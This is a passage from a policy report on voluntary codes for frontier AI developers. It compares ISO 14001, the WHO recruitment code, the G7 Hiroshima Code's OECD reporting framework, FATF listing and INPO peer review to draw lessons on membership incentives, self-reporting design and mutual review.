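ISO 14001 is a standard for how organisations manage their environmental effects. It covers mostly the same issues as Responsible Care's environmental rules, but has required outside audits from the start. By 2010, about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had joined. Customers helped it spread. American carmakers, for example, required their suppliers to adopt it, so a supplier without a certificate could lose business.

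Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Researchers disagree about how widely such results apply. According to Berliner and Prakash, Dahlström and colleagues found in 2003 that certification did not improve the regulatory performance of British facilities. Russo found in 2002 that certification reduced pollution, while Andrews and colleagues found some evidence in 2003 that it had no effect.

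In their 2013 review, Potoski and Prakash concluded that the standard modestly improved environmental performance, citing evidence from the United States, Japan, Turkey, Israel and India. They helped develop club theory and were partly reviewing their own work, but the pattern is plausible. Government regulations set clear limits for the American facilities, and officials could punish breaches. An audited management system may do more good when it helps a company comply with rules set by someone else.

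### What a frontier AI code could offer its members

A good reputation may not be enough to persuade AI developers to accept expensive duties, so a sponsor could add more tangible benefits. The table lists five, each with a way to make it depend on a developer's conduct and not just its signature.

| Benefit | Does it exist today? | How to make it depend on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Hiroshima Code offers signatories an advantage | End the contract if an outside audit finds a serious breach |
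| Public computing power and state testing | Both exist, but neither code makes them a benefit of signing | Give members that pass their audits priority for computing time |
| Cheaper insurance | Some private cover for AI agents depends on audits, but the Seoul and Hiroshima texts offer no insurance terms | Raise the premium after a failed audit |
| Access to customers | Some buyers ask for general security or AI management certificates, but neither code is such a certificate | Require a current certificate in each contract |
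| Legal protection | Yes, in the EU, where signatories can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act | Withdraw the protection from a signatory that breaks the code |

Government contracts are probably the easiest benefit for a sponsor to add, because governments already set conditions for their suppliers. They are most useful if several developers sell similar models, since a defence ministry that depends on one company's model will find it hard to cancel the contract.

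Government testing of models is less suitable as a reward for joining. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models through arrangements with individual developers. These tests can give a developer expert help with dangers that it can't easily study alone. But refusing to test an outsider's model would leave the public less protected from a company that has made the fewest commitments. Governments could safely reserve computing time for members, but this would mainly attract smaller developers, since the largest have their own.

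The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. Insurance has a different weakness. An insurer can set a fair price for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from an agent giving customers wrong information, but it has little data on catastrophes, and the losses from one could exceed what it could pay.

Customers can put pressure on developers if they agree on which certificate to ask for. ISO published a standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and auditors already certify companies against it. Like ISO 14001, it mostly concerns a company's procedures. A buyer who asks for the certificate learns something about how a developer is organised, but not whether its newest model could help someone build a weapon.

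Legal protection is the strongest benefit now on offer. The Commission accepts the EU code as a way to show compliance and must take commitments under it into account when it sets fines. Meta still declined to sign. Legal protection can also make cheating easier if it means fewer inspections. The EPA promised no special treatment to members of 33/50, its programme on toxic emissions. Yet Potoski and Prakash report Innes and Sam's finding that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for members and rose by 8 per cent for others. An AI regulator should relax its own checks only where an outside auditor has made equivalent ones.

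### When one important developer stays out

In the chemical industry, companies that stayed out of Responsible Care tended to be small or to make few chemicals. Lenox thinks their absence probably mattered little to outsiders. Large companies such as Dow and DuPont kept the programme going because they suffered most from the industry's poor reputation, even though others benefited without contributing.

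Frontier AI has only a dozen or so developers, so they can watch each other closely and a sponsor can negotiate with each one. Nuclear power had similar advantages. King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that had fewer members and a government regulator behind it. Joseph Rees considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It twice shared its own assessment of a member with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Most places have no such regulator for frontier AI.

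With so few developers, each absence also matters more. In the earlier example, testing cost a developer 40 if its rivals tested too and 90 if none of them did. One absentee could push the cost close to 90, because customers who don't want to wait could switch to it. The cost would stay nearer to 40 if the absentee had too little computing power to serve them or customers distrusted its models.

The signatories in that example complied only while the cost stayed below 45. If a non-member pushed it to 46, one signatory would stop testing. The others would then face another untested rival and could stop testing too.

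A code could therefore introduce its duties in two stages. Easier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, would apply as soon as a company signed, and more demanding ones would apply only once enough of its rivals had joined. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A frontier AI code could name six developers and require five of them to join before the more demanding duties applied. If it required all six, any one of them could block those duties by staying out.

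Developers would struggle to arrange this themselves. As Lenox points out, competition law limits how far companies can act together against a rival that refuses to join. Competition authorities might also scrutinize an agreement among rivals to delay their products. A government sponsor can ask those authorities for guidance or change the law, but it can't remove the risk just by running the code.

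### Chinese developers

China is the hardest case among the absentees. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 but did not join the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit the following year. The Hiroshima Code came from the G7, which does not include China, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord of September 2026.

Chinese companies are better represented in the Seoul commitments. Zhipu AI signed at the start, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but none of the three had published a safety framework by December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, are not signatories.

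Membership did little to protect Zhipu from trade restrictions by an ally of the code's sponsors. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed, the United States put the company on a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. The US government cited reasons related to China's military, and nothing in the Seoul text ruled out such a listing. But the case shows how hard it would be to offer Chinese developers computing power or government contracts in return for joining a code that Western governments sponsor.

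In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, also signed domestic AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close links to China's industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments, but they do not require a company to publish thresholds or to stop developing a model it can't make safe.

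Signing the Chinese commitments may bring a benefit that signing the Seoul ones does not, because a company in China has good reason to want the ministry's approval. That could make companies follow the commitments more carefully, or just make them more eager to sign. Without outside audits, foreigners can't tell which, so American developers get little reassurance from the Chinese text that their rivals are running the same tests.

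ISO 14001 is a precedent for joint membership. Potoski and Prakash note that Chinese government agencies helped persuade companies to join it, and that companies in exporting countries were more likely to adopt it when it was common among their foreign customers. A technical standard that both countries helped write, with auditors that both accepted, might therefore attract Chinese developers more easily than a code from the G7. Customer pressure would be weaker than in manufacturing, though, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and a foreign company can use a downloaded model without signing a contract with its developer.

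## Making signatories report on themselves

Outsiders need to know what a code's signatories do in order to judge them, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the signatories. Many sponsors therefore ask them to describe their own conduct, usually by answering a standard questionnaire. The answers are weak evidence of compliance because each signatory chooses what to mention, but preparing them may change what a signatory does.

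### How writing a report could change conduct

Suppose an AI developer must report every year on how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. Somebody there has to collect the facts from engineers, lawyers and security staff, who may rarely talk to each other. A manager who reads the draft may learn that nobody tested the smaller models, and order the tests before the report comes out. Once the report is public, customers, journalists and campaigners can use it to press the company to do more, and a year later they can check whether anything improved.

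Self-reporting can fail in several ways. A communications team can write the report from public policies without speaking to an engineer. A manager who notices a gap can change the report's wording without changing the testing. Outsiders may not read the report, or may have no way to make the company care what they think. And if next year's report covers different models or counts tests differently, nobody can compare it with this year's.

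American companies had a similar experience with "conflict minerals". The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial statute, required them to disclose each year whether certain minerals came from mines that armed groups controlled in the Congo. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020) describes the first reports as uninformative, since companies typically claimed that they couldn't determine who controlled the mines. But having to report led some companies to start tracing their supplies and sharing methods for doing so, and auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free. These companies had a legal duty to report, so a voluntary code may not produce the same effort.

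### Reports to human rights committees

Human rights treaties are a closer comparison. They bind the states that ratify them and require those states to report, but nobody can do much to a government that doesn't.

Each of the nine main UN human rights treaties has a committee of 10 to 23 independent experts. States generally have to report to it every two to five years. Government officials then usually meet the committee in Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. The experts ask about missing information and about earlier recommendations on which they see no progress. Campaign groups can submit their own accounts, known as shadow reports. The committee then publishes its recommendations, which most commentators consider non-binding.

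Creamer and Simmons, in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, assembled original data on states' reports to the Committee Against Torture and found that the reporting process influenced how widespread torture and inhumane treatment were. They also studied reports on women's rights and found, using several statistical techniques, that the more often states took part in reporting, the better they did on the relevant measures.

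States that reported did not start with better records than those that didn't, so the result isn't simply due to better-behaved states choosing to report. Some governments may have kept reporting because they had already become more willing to reform, and this is harder to rule out. Von Stein raised the same problem about countries that accepted the IMF's Article VIII.

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons tried to explain the improvement. They documented four ways in which reporting could help:

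- officials absorb the treaty's standards by discussing them with the experts
- ministries learn to collect and analyse the relevant information
- campaigners and journalists use the material at home
- courts and other legal bodies draw on the committees' views

Reports had become more thorough and candid over time, and more local groups were submitting shadow reports. Creamer and Simmons did not test whether each of the four caused improvements, and they stressed that many other influences shape a country's human rights record.

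Their evidence concerns reports that experts question and campaigners challenge, so it gives much less support to a system in which a company fills in a form and nobody replies. The committees became more demanding only gradually. In the 1980s, members from the Soviet bloc stopped them from judging individual states, and the committees began to publish recommendations for each country only after the Cold War.

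Signatories may also be less likely to report at all under a non-binding text. In 1967, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on discrimination against women. UN bodies then asked governments for voluntary reports on what they were doing about it, but few cooperated. The binding convention that followed in 1979 required reports.

### The WHO code on recruiting health workers

The World Health Organization (WHO) has collected reports on a non-binding code for longer than most sponsors have. Its member states adopted the Global Code of Practice on the International Recruitment of Health Personnel in 2010. Under the code, governments should avoid actively recruiting doctors and nurses from developing countries that have critical shortages of them. Each government is supposed to name an authority responsible for the subject and complete a questionnaire every three years. The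 table gives the number of reports WHO (2025) counted in each round.

| Round | States that reported | Share of the 194 member states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 56 | 29 |
| 2015–2016 | 74 | 38 |
| 2018–2019 | 80 | 41 |
| 2021–2022 | 80 | 41 |
| 2024–2025 (by 30 September 2024) | 86 | 44 |

The total has risen slowly, but the states that report keep changing. Of the 80 that reported in 2021–2022, 28 had not reported again by September 2024, while 34 states outside that group had reported. So for many countries, nobody can compare one report with the last.

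By comparison, reporting reached 99 per cent under the International Health Regulations after 18 years and 74 per cent under the tobacco control convention, both of which are binding. WHO attributes the higher rates to compulsory reporting and to dedicated money and staff. The comparison can't separate these causes, so a well-funded voluntary code might do better than this one.

The missing reports also skew the record towards destination countries. Eight of the ten main ones reported in the latest round, but only 16 of the 55 countries that WHO considers most vulnerable to losing staff did. The vulnerable countries could best describe whether foreign employers are still recruiting their nurses.

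Some questions also produce uninformative answers. For example, 81 of 86 states said they were taking measures to keep their health workforce sustainable, which could mean almost anything. States reported 94 agreements with other countries on health workers, but said how many people had moved for only 33 of them.

An expert group advising WHO distinguished "legal" effectiveness, such as new laws and completed reports, from "behavioural" effectiveness, meaning what governments do about recruitment and staffing. The evidence is better for legal effects. Germany has a law against actively recruiting health workers from the 55 countries, and 36 states reported laws or policies in line with the code. But many health workers from the 55 countries still apply for jobs abroad on their own initiative.

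Early evidence suggested that the WHO code did not reduce recruitment. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016) surveyed officials, recruiters and other specialists in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States four years after the code's adoption. Respondents reported no significant policy changes as a direct result of the code. But only 44 of the 393 people in the sampling frame replied. Tam and colleagues also noted that WHO had no way to verify governments' answers to WHO's questionnaire.

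In *Changes in Physician Emigration and Density After the 2010 WHO Global Code*, Ramesh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) later used data on where doctors moved to compare 56 countries that had shortages with 116 that didn't, from 2000 to 2021. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that after 2010 about 47 fewer doctors a year left each shortage country for the mostly rich members of the OECD, a reduction of nearly 30 per cent.

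The effect was strongest in the early years. From 2010 to 2014, the estimate was 60 fewer doctors per country per year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 107. From 2015 to 2021, it was 30 fewer, but the interval ran from 85 fewer to 24 more, so there may have been no effect. The number of doctors per person in shortage countries also fell further behind the number elsewhere.

The study is better evidence than the survey, but its estimate may be too high. If a hospital hired a doctor from a country without a shortage instead of one from a country with a shortage, departures fell in one group and rose in the other, so the method counts the switch twice. Something else that affected the two groups differently after 2010 could also explain part of the result.

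The estimated effect was largest when the fewest states reported and faded as more did, which gives little support to the idea that reporting caused it. The effect might have faded faster without the reports, but nobody has tested that.

In May 2026, member states approved amendments to the code (WHO 2026). The code now covers care workers, applies during emergencies, and encourages destination countries to invest in the health systems from which they recruit. According to the Center for Global Development's *Amendments to the Code Regulating Health Worker Mobility Were Adopted*, many existing agreements describe such investment vaguely and include no robust way to track it. A question about how much each government has spent would therefore be a useful addition to the questionnaire.

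### The Hiroshima Code and its first reports

The main self-reporting system for AI belongs to the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish what systems can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate.
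4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to show that AI made a piece of content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks to society, safety and security.
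9. Prioritise systems that help with major problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data that systems use.

The code sets no numerical thresholds for these actions. A developer could follow most of them in many ways, so it has to explain in its report what it chose to do.

At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire around the eleven actions. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened the final version in February 2025. Any organisation in the field can answer, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Reporting is voluntary (CADE, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*),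 and each report is the organisation's own account of its conduct.

Official accounts of the first round give different totals because organisations kept sending reports. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced 19 in April 2025. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) listed 24 in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* in January 2026, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* put the total at 25 by May. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now treats all 25 as the first round.

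Of the 24 organisations on Bogen and colleagues' list, nine were Japanese and seven were American. None was from the United Kingdom, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported, but Meta, xAI and Mistral AI did not, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The reports ranged from nine pages to Microsoft's 60. Anthropic's had ten pages, and the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had 14. Length is a poor measure of quality, but such a varied group was unlikely to give answers that were easy to compare.

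### What the OECD learned from the answers

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents describing their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger companies were testing watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations had adopted them.

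These findings are a useful survey of common practice, but they can't show that the code changed anything, because the organisations chose to take part and there was no earlier round for comparison. Other rules may also explain some of the conduct. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) points out that respondents emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

Some evidence supports the first step in the mechanism, in which a company learns about itself. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. But they were volunteers describing their experience to the organisation that ran the exercise. A better test would be to ask each company for one practice it changed while writing its report, with the date and the document recording the change.

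The OECD acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. The study that accompanies Bogen and colleagues' list found that the flexible format helped different kinds of organisations take part but made comparison harder. Participants wanted clearer guidance and more structured answers. They also strongly objected to anyone ranking the reports, because a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining.

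Their objection has some merit, because a company that reports five failed safety tests may look worse than one that ran no tests. But customers and governments can't reward good conduct without comparing companies. The OECD could publish the same kinds of facts about every company without combining them into a score, and let readers decide which matter.

### Version 2.0 and the turn to smaller firms

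The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), it is simpler and focuses particularly on small and medium-sized firms. It separates organisations that develop models from those that build applications and those that only use AI systems, so each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents.

Separating the roles should make comparison easier, since a school that uses a chatbot no longer has to answer as if it had trained one. But more reports from small firms will reveal little about the most dangerous models, so the OECD could receive 100 reports next time, four times as many as before, and learn nothing more about frontier AI.

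When the new questionnaire was launched, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it. They included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not among them. At least 14 of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues listed had promised to report again, and others may do so without having promised.

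The OECD accepts reports at any time and invites organisations to update them every year. It set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for reports to be included in its next analysis. The OECD describes the information in the reports as comparable, but a company's 2026 answers will be hard to compare with its 2025 ones because the questions have changed.

### Rewriting a question

One answer from the first round illustrates the problem. Developers of highly capable models reported, in the OECD's summary, that they had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. A company could repeat that answer every year, whether it had tested every model or none. A more useful question would be:

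> List every model you released between 1 January and 31 December. For each one, state whether you tested it before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, how many days outside testers had with it, whether it reached your threshold, and whether you delayed or restricted its release as a result.

The table summarises some invented answers.

| | Company A, 2026 | Company A, 2027 | Company B, 2027 |
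|---|---|---|---|
| Models released | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Models tested before release | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Median days for outside testers | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Models that reached the threshold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Releases delayed or restricted | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both years, Company A could truthfully have written that it had thresholds and tested its models. The figures show that it went from testing every model to testing half of them, and gave outsiders less than half as much time. It reported that no models reached the threshold in 2027, but this is not reassuring because it left three models untested.

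The row for the number of days given to outside testers can be compared directly between the two companies, but the row for the number of models that reached the threshold can be compared only if both companies use the same threshold and the same test. The sponsor must also define "model", or a company could call a new model an update and leave it out.

### Designing reports that outsiders can use

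A sponsor should keep a short set of questions unchanged for several years so that answers can be compared over time. Participants in the Hiroshima process suggested updating the questionnaire annually to keep up with the technology, and new questions can go in a separate part. UN human rights committees let a government file one document of background information for all the treaties and update it when necessary. AI developers could do the same for facts that several codes require, which would leave them more time for the questions that differ.

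If companies can choose when to report, they can do so just after a good year and stay silent after a bad one. A fixed deadline and a fixed reporting period make this harder. Because developers may release several important models in a year, they could also file a one-page update within 30 days of each major release.

**Naming those who don't report.** The OECD can't easily call a company late under the Hiroshima Code, because companies never sign it. It could, however, publish a list of the organisations that promised a report, showing which had delivered one. Governments could go further and list every developer of frontier models, marking those that hadn't reported. This would also put pressure on developers that avoid making promises. But threatening to remove a company from a list may produce only paperwork, as with the Global Compact's progress reports.

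**Checking a sample.** Outside checkers don't have to examine every answer to make lying risky. Suppose a company reports on ten releases and misdescribes two of them. A checker who picks three at random and examines the original test records will find at least one false description with a probability of

1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 0.53

Checking five releases would raise this to 78 per cent. The company must not know in advance which releases the checker will choose, and the checker must have access to the records. Sampling from the company's list won't find models left off it, so the checker should also compare the list with the company's product announcements and internal release records.

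Some answers could help an attacker, for example by revealing how to get around a safeguard. A developer could give these answers in full to a government testing body and publish a shorter version. The testing body would then state publicly whether the shorter version was accurate. The sponsor should define in advance what developers may withhold from the public version, or they will treat embarrassing facts as sensitive.

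Companies may also fear punishment for admitting a failure. Creamer and Simmons note that American energy regulators have often closed cases without penalty when a company reported its own violation. The sponsor of an AI code could promise to treat a missed test more leniently if the company discloses it than if a checker finds it. That promise would encourage companies to report only if checkers found enough missed tests to make silence riskier than disclosure.

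## Having signatories examine one another

A code's sponsor can have signatories check one another. In a peer review, a few signatories examine another's conduct against criteria they have all accepted, and the whole group then discusses the findings. Governments review one another this way on money laundering, bribery and human rights, among other subjects, and so do National Contact Points. Officials who do the same work at home know where to look and can recognise a poor excuse. But they may be allies or competitors of the party they review, and they know they will be reviewed too.

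### Where a review can become too lenient

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, runs one of the most demanding peer reviews, which it calls mutual evaluations. A country first answers questions about its laws, and a team of experts decides which risks to examine closely. The team then visits the country to see how well the laws work and drafts a report with ratings. The country comments on the draft, the members debate the report and publish it, and the country later reports what it has done about the problems.

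At each step, the country or its friends may be able to soften the result.

| Step | What happens | How the result can become too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The country describes its laws and practice | It leaves out weak areas, and nobody else submits evidence |
| Choice of reviewers | The organisation assembles a team | Friendly governments supply the reviewers |
| Visit | The team interviews officials and companies | The host decides whom the team meets |
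| Draft | The team proposes findings, and the country comments | Negotiation removes the sharpest criticism |
| Debate | All members discuss the draft | Allies defend the country and expect the same in return |
| Publication | The organisation releases the report | The country withholds its consent |
| Follow-up | The country reports on its progress | Members accept new promises as progress |

Voting rules strongly affect the debate. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the assessors alone decide which ratings to propose, and members can overrule them only by consensus. The assessed country has no vote. Suppose 20 members vote and each is 90 per cent likely to agree to soften a finding, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Now suppose instead that members need a consensus to adopt the report, and each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting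 on a friendly country's behalf. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 88 per cent.

Publication rules also vary. Governments that have joined the UN Convention against Corruption review one another, but the UN automatically publishes only a summary of each review. The reviewed state decides whether to publish the full report.

### How FATF came to publish lists

The G7 created FATF in 1989 to deal with the profits of the drug trade. It now has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. Its recommendations don't bind anyone. Members at first relied on reviews and discussion and rejected a blacklist, but they changed their minds in 2000. The present system of lists dates from 2010.

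If a country gets enough failing ratings, FATF gives it time to improve. If it makes too little progress, members can put it on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates (FATF, 2026). The "black list" is for high-risk countries that have not done enough. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but greylisting carries no formal penalty.

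The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks supply one. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she calls this market enforcement, and it works in several steps:

1. National regulators require banks to look harder at risky customers and fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches.
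2. Banks need a simple way to judge risk, so they include FATF's lists in their calculations.
3. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there.
4. The country's own banks press their government to pass the laws that FATF wants.

FATF's recommendations are non-binding, but national laws make banks pay attention to its lists. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American banks to consider FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their procedures.

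### Does listing change the law?

In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse said that only about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, eight years after the September 11 attacks, but more than 100 had them by 2015. None of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. Morse also estimated that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This presumably compares the rate of adoption at any given time, since the shares after five years differ only fourfold.

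This is unusually good evidence that a non-binding process changed what governments did. A selection effect is a less likely explanation than usual, because the countries FATF listed started behind and then overtook unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil, which were slower to adopt comprehensive laws. Some of the listed countries might have caught up anyway, since they had the most room to improve, but that can't easily explain why they moved ahead.

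It is harder to show that banks caused the change. Morse found that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking was most important, which fits her explanation. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad lobbied for reform after lending from foreign banks fell. But a listed country is also told exactly what to fix and by when, and embarrassment alone may be enough to get a minister's attention. Turkey, a FATF member, changed its law only after FATF threatened to suspend it.

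*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) questioned whether listing does any financial harm. Morse had estimated that listing reduced lending from foreign banks by about 14 per cent. In later work, Case-Ruchala and Nance found that this estimate used only 656 quarterly observations, because many countries lacked data on other economic conditions. With 2,680 observations, the estimated fall was 2 or 3 per cent and no longer statistically significant. They suggested that banks pay less attention to FATF's lists than people assume, partly because banks can buy much more detailed information about individual customers.

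More recent evidence suggests otherwise. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, looked for sudden changes around the date FATF published each decision. They estimated that greylisting reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with the effect concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned.

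The size of the financial effect is therefore still in dispute, but governments may respond to the threat of blacklisting alone. An official once compared that threat to "a gun to the head", and a government that sees it that way will act before it loses any money. Similarly, a public list under an AI code might work even if customers hardly react to it, but only for as long as developers expect them to.

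### Laws without enforcement, and harm to poor countries

Countries have widely adopted the rules FATF wants but often fail to apply them, as Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*. In one experiment, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules better than those in rich countries.

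Evidence on whether FATF listing reduces terrorism is mixed. Morse reported that attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries adopted comprehensive laws, but cautioned that these countries might also have taken other measures. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* describes doctoral research in which terrorism was still rising three years after listing. Neither result establishes the effect of listing, since FATF may list countries where the threat is already growing.

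FATF has responded by giving more weight to results in its evaluations. Belgium and Malaysia were the first members evaluated this way, according to FATF (2025). Assessors will find results harder to judge than laws, because nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. Reviewers of AI developers would have the same problem when they assessed what developers do as well as what their safety frameworks say.

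Listing also harms people who have done nothing wrong. International banks earn little in small, poor countries, so they may leave instead of paying for extra checks. Nauru and Vanuatu each had a period when no international bank would serve them. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the African research group Civic Advisory Hub complains that greylisting more often produces overreaction than real reform. Al-Jarani argues that developing countries can't spare the resources to follow FATF's standards but can't risk being listed.

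In October 2024, FATF changed its criteria to give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It now normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk (FATF (2024)). This addresses part of the complaint about uneven treatment. FATF has listed several European jurisdictions, including Bulgaria and Monaco, which came off the grey list in October 2026. But the United States has never been listed, even though its 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for rules on who really owns a company. Countries outside FATF must also follow standards that its members wrote.

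### Reviews that carry no penalty

Every UN member goes through the Universal Periodic Review of its human rights record about every five years. The government submits a report, and the UN adds two summaries, one of its own bodies' findings and one of submissions from campaigners and other groups. Other governments then question the country's representatives and make recommendations in a public session of three and a half hours. The country announces which recommendations it accepts and merely "notes" the rest. A government that ignores the recommendations faces no penalty, but others can raise the subject again at its next review.

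UPR Info, a non-profit group in Geneva, found in *Beyond Promises* (2014) that governments had fully or partly implemented 48 per cent of recommendations about two and a half years after their reviews. There is no baseline for what governments would have done without the reviews, and some of the recommendations concerned reforms that were already under way. Governments also choose which recommendations to accept, and they more readily accept a request to "continue efforts" than one to repeal a particular law.

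Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018) that governments taking part in the review went easier on their strategic partners. But a government was more likely to accept a critical recommendation from a partner than the same one from a less friendly state. Excluding allies would therefore remove some leniency, but also the critics a government is most likely to listen to. A mixed team is probably better, with people who have no close ties to the country deciding the ratings.

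Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen compared five peer reviews in *Fears of Peers?* (2019), using a survey and interviews with participants. They distinguished peer pressure, which comes from other governments in the room, from public pressure, which comes from journalists, campaigners and voters. The amount of each varied between reviews. The best explanations were how the review was organised and whether participants accepted that pressure was a proper part of it. Neither the subject of the review nor the participants' expertise explained the differences.

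This suggests that AI developers could put real pressure on one another, even though their subject is new and technical, if they agree at the outset that criticism is part of the process. But Carraro and colleagues measured participants' perceptions, and diplomats can feel pressure without their countries changing any laws. The evidence of changed laws is much clearer for FATF. Its reviews differ from the UN's in several ways, so the lists may not be the only reason for those changes.

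### Nuclear operators as hostages of one another

Companies can also review one another. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year, and they have paid for it ever since. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, lists periodic evaluation among INPO's tasks.

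About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies to each plant. The team watches operators at work for about two weeks, then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the chief executives of all the member companies at a private meeting. Plant managers find it harder to explain to their boss why a competitor's plant did better than to argue with an inspector. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this combination of severe private criticism and chief executives' involvement.

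Operators also face financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, and the commentator Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, a US liability law, requires all reactor operators to help pay for a serious accident at any one of them, an arrangement Devanney calls a "suicide pact". Joseph Rees made the same point in the title of his book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another accident could have led the public to demand the closure of every plant, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran theirs.

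American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the late 2000s. That is only weak evidence that INPO made plants safer, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter and a plant can run more often without being safer. According to Rees, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The government shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the board of the plant's owner that the company's management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left. Private pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

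The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has run similar reviews worldwide since operators founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. Like INPO, it keeps its reports confidential, but its members don't share a regulator or liability law. Its reviews did not prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011, and WANO then decided to review plants more often.

### Do AI developers share the same fate?

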